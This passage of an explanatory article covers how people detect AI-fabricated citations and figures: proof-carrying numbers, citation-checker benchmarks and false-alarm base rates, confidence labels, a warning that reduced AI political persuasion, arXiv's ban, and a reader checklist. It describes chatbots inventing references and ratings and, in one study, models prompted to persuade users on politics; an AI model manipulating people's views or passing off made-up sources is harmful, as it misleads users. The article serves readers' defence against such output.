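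The test favors DBLP, because every paper came from it and its records served as the correct answers. Szeider did not test what happens when a user half remembers a paper that does not exist, which is when a model would be most likely to supply something similar instead.

### Marking a number as verified

A model can also miscopy a number that it has in front of it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* proposes that the program displaying an answer should check its numbers against a data source. The paper's example is the World Bank's figure of 5.7% for Philippine economic growth in 2024:

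1. The system retrieves a record with an identifier, the measure (growth), the country, the year, the value (5.7) and the unit (%).
2. The model writes its sentence and attaches a hidden tag to the number, naming the record.
3. The display program finds the record and compares its value with the number, using a rule that the developer or the data provider has set.
4. If they match, the program adds a mark that shows the reader where the number came from.

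The model cannot add the mark itself, because the display program ignores any tick or "verified" that the model writes. The result depends on the tag and the rule.

| What the model writes | Rule | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7, tagged | Exact match | Verified |
| 6, tagged | Exact match | Warning |
| 6, tagged | Rounding to a whole number allowed | Verified |
| "about 5.8", tagged | Within 0.2, if the text says "about" | Verified |
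| 5.7, no tag | Any | No mark |

The paper also gives 6% as an example of a wrong figure for Philippine growth, but a lenient rule would accept it as verified. A provider of drug dosage information might require an exact match, while a newspaper could reasonably accept "about 6%".

The comparison checks the value but not the sentence around it. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and tagged the Philippine record, the number would apparently still pass, though a reader who opened the source details could spot the mistake. The mark also does not show that the dataset is right or that the model's conclusion follows from it.

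The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a number is wrong, since the model may have failed to tag a correct one. The method works best for questions that an official dataset can answer. No such dataset contains a value score for filter jugs, so the Alder 200's 9.1 would always appear unmarked, like any other rating the model made up. Readers could at least distinguish it from a checked figure beside it.

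### What citation checkers get wrong

Editors and reviewers see only the finished reference list. To test programs that could check it for them, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real papers for *CiteAudit* and verified them by hand. A reference counted as faulty if the work did not exist or if key details, such as the authors, were wrong.

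| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 (18%) | 306 (11%) |

GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the genuine references from real papers, but in another test it flagged none of 3,586 genuine references from bibliographic databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 26% of the genuine references from real papers and 94% of those from databases. Shi and colleagues describe the results of the two tests as consistent, but they statistically compared only how often GPTZero caught faulty references. The false alarm rate on one collection of references is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

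Part of the problem may be that general chatbots do not reliably search when told to. CiteAudit's tool makes searching a fixed step. It extracts the references from the PDF, compares them with references it has already verified, searches the web for the rest, and then consults scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. Last, a language model compares the details. The tool's lead in the table is impressive, although the same team built the tool and the test.

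Database access alone does not make a model reliable at checking references. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference, the model caught 96.7% of the faulty references but also flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, and every database lacks many real papers. A better rule is to flag a reference only if several databases lack it or if a record contradicts its details.

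Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage system, in which their own rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of faulty references and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. They treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

For nearly all the language models, the hardest faults to detect were titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and author lists swapped between papers. Checkers also differ in what they count as a fault. A real paper listed under the wrong conference might be classed as a hallucination or an ordinary mistake, and Kim and colleagues found that changing this definition changed which checker ranked first.

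### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good checker mostly raises false alarms when few references are faulty, because there are so many genuine ones to get wrong. If a share *π* of references is faulty, and the checker catches a share *d* of those but also flags a share *f* of the genuine ones, the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The table is an illustrative example. It applies the rates of CiteAudit's tool (*d* = 95.1%, *f* = 5.2%) to 10,000 references.

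| Share of references that are faulty | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 505 | 73% |
| 0.4% | 38 | 514 | 93% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 516 | 99% |

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate for a conference. The lower rates are close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv and Xu and colleagues' count for computer science conferences. With GPT-5.2's rates instead, the 2% row would have 157 correct alarms and 4,678 false ones. Even for the best checker that Kim and colleagues did not design, only about 16% of alarms would be correct at the 2% rate.

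False alarms add up over a reference list. If each genuine reference has an independent 5.2% chance of being flagged, a paper with 40 genuine references has an 88% chance of at least one flag. Rejecting every flagged paper would therefore punish most researchers whose references are all genuine. The machine learning conference ICLR used an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but it reported a significant number of false alarms.

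Some methods raise far fewer false alarms. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the program wrongly flagged about 1,800 of 2.2 million references, or 0.08%, counting websites and other non-academic sources as false alarms. But it compared only titles, so it would have missed a reference with a real title and invented authors.

A lenient check like this is better for screening thousands of papers, but a strict one is more useful to an author checking their own list. With 40 genuine references, the author can expect about two false alarms, which take a few minutes to look up.

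### Labels and warnings for readers

Chatbots could also label each answer to show readers how reliable it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such labels on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One put the maximum dose at up to 7,400 mg a day instead of the correct 2,400 mg.

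Some answers came with source icons, a statement of high or low confidence, or both. The researchers assigned the confidence level at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. People who saw a confidence statement gave the answers these average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answers | 3.62 |
| Labelled high confidence | 3.77 |
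| Labelled low confidence | 3.62 |

A label that carried no information about the answer thus changed people's ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, and people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. An accurate label would help most in that situation, and a misleading one would do the most harm.

The type of label no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. This is little evidence against labels, because people who know the answer don't need a label, and ordinary users are rarely told whether an answer is correct. The experiment also cannot show how much accurate labels would help, because its labels were no more accurate than chance. Labels based on a model's own stated confidence might be little better, since in Alrajeh's tests that confidence was nearly as high for fabricated citations as for correct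 answers.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. A clear definition beside the number might prevent some of this confusion.

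In a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users, 94.7% said they sometimes, but not always, verified answers. They may not check often. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people moved the mouse over a citation in only about a tenth of the answers that had one.

Warnings before a conversation look more promising, at least for politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and the model tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

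The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

Trust in AI in general fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people without making them cynical. The result is weaker evidence that people became better at judging claims. The model always argued for one side, and the experiments did not compare true claims with false ones, so someone who discounted everything the model said would produce the same result. When Pradhan and Goley told AI readers to verify statistics, these AI readers usually gave less weight to valid figures as well.

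The warning was also accurate, because the model had been instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that invents a reference in a product recommendation may have no such instruction, so a warning about manipulation might seem irrelevant. Feedback on past answers has also been shown to reduce repeat users' reliance on an unreliable assistant, but they need a source for that feedback.

### arXiv's one-year ban

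Publishers can give authors a reason to check AI output before submitting it. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have plainly not checked. He reasoned that, after such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Examples of such evidence include hallucinated references, comments the model left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results.

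Authors may still use AI. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing policy and requires "incontrovertible evidence". After the ban ends, some authors will have to make several submissions, typically three, of work that has already passed peer review before arXiv lifts the restriction. All the authors normally share responsibility, unless somebody added a name without permission. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the group identify and discipline the person responsible.

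A high standard of evidence makes sense when most automatic alarms are false, but it also makes the rule laborious to enforce. A detection program and complaints from readers can identify suspect papers, but somebody still has to establish that a reference does not exist. The hand search by Xu and colleagues took about a month, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv receives thousands of invented references in that time. The experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

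The rule could still deter authors, because looking up their own references is far less trouble than a year's ban. But an author can satisfy it by confirming that every reference exists, without reading any of them.

### Checking one paragraph

Someone who has a single paragraph to check, such as the recommendation of the Alder 200, can ask four questions:

1. **Does the source exist?** Search for the exact title in an index and compare the authors, year and journal. A working link is not enough, and neither is an assurance from the chatbot that supplied the reference.
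2. **Does it say this?** Open the source and find the passage. An abstract may confirm the topic without confirming the claim.
3. **Where does the number come from?** Look for the measurement or calculation, and see whether it could justify so many digits. If there is none to be found, treat the number as unsupported, which is not the same as false.
4. **Does the verdict survive without it?** Cross out whatever failed the earlier checks and read the paragraph again.

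In the Alder answer, a search for Hartmann and Oyelaran would find nothing, and a reader couldn't trace the 97.3% or the 9.1 to a test or a method. With those crossed out, only the recommendation is left. The jug may still be good, but the answer gives the shopper no reason to think so. A reader short of time can start with the last question, since a reference that doesn't affect the verdict may not be worth looking up.
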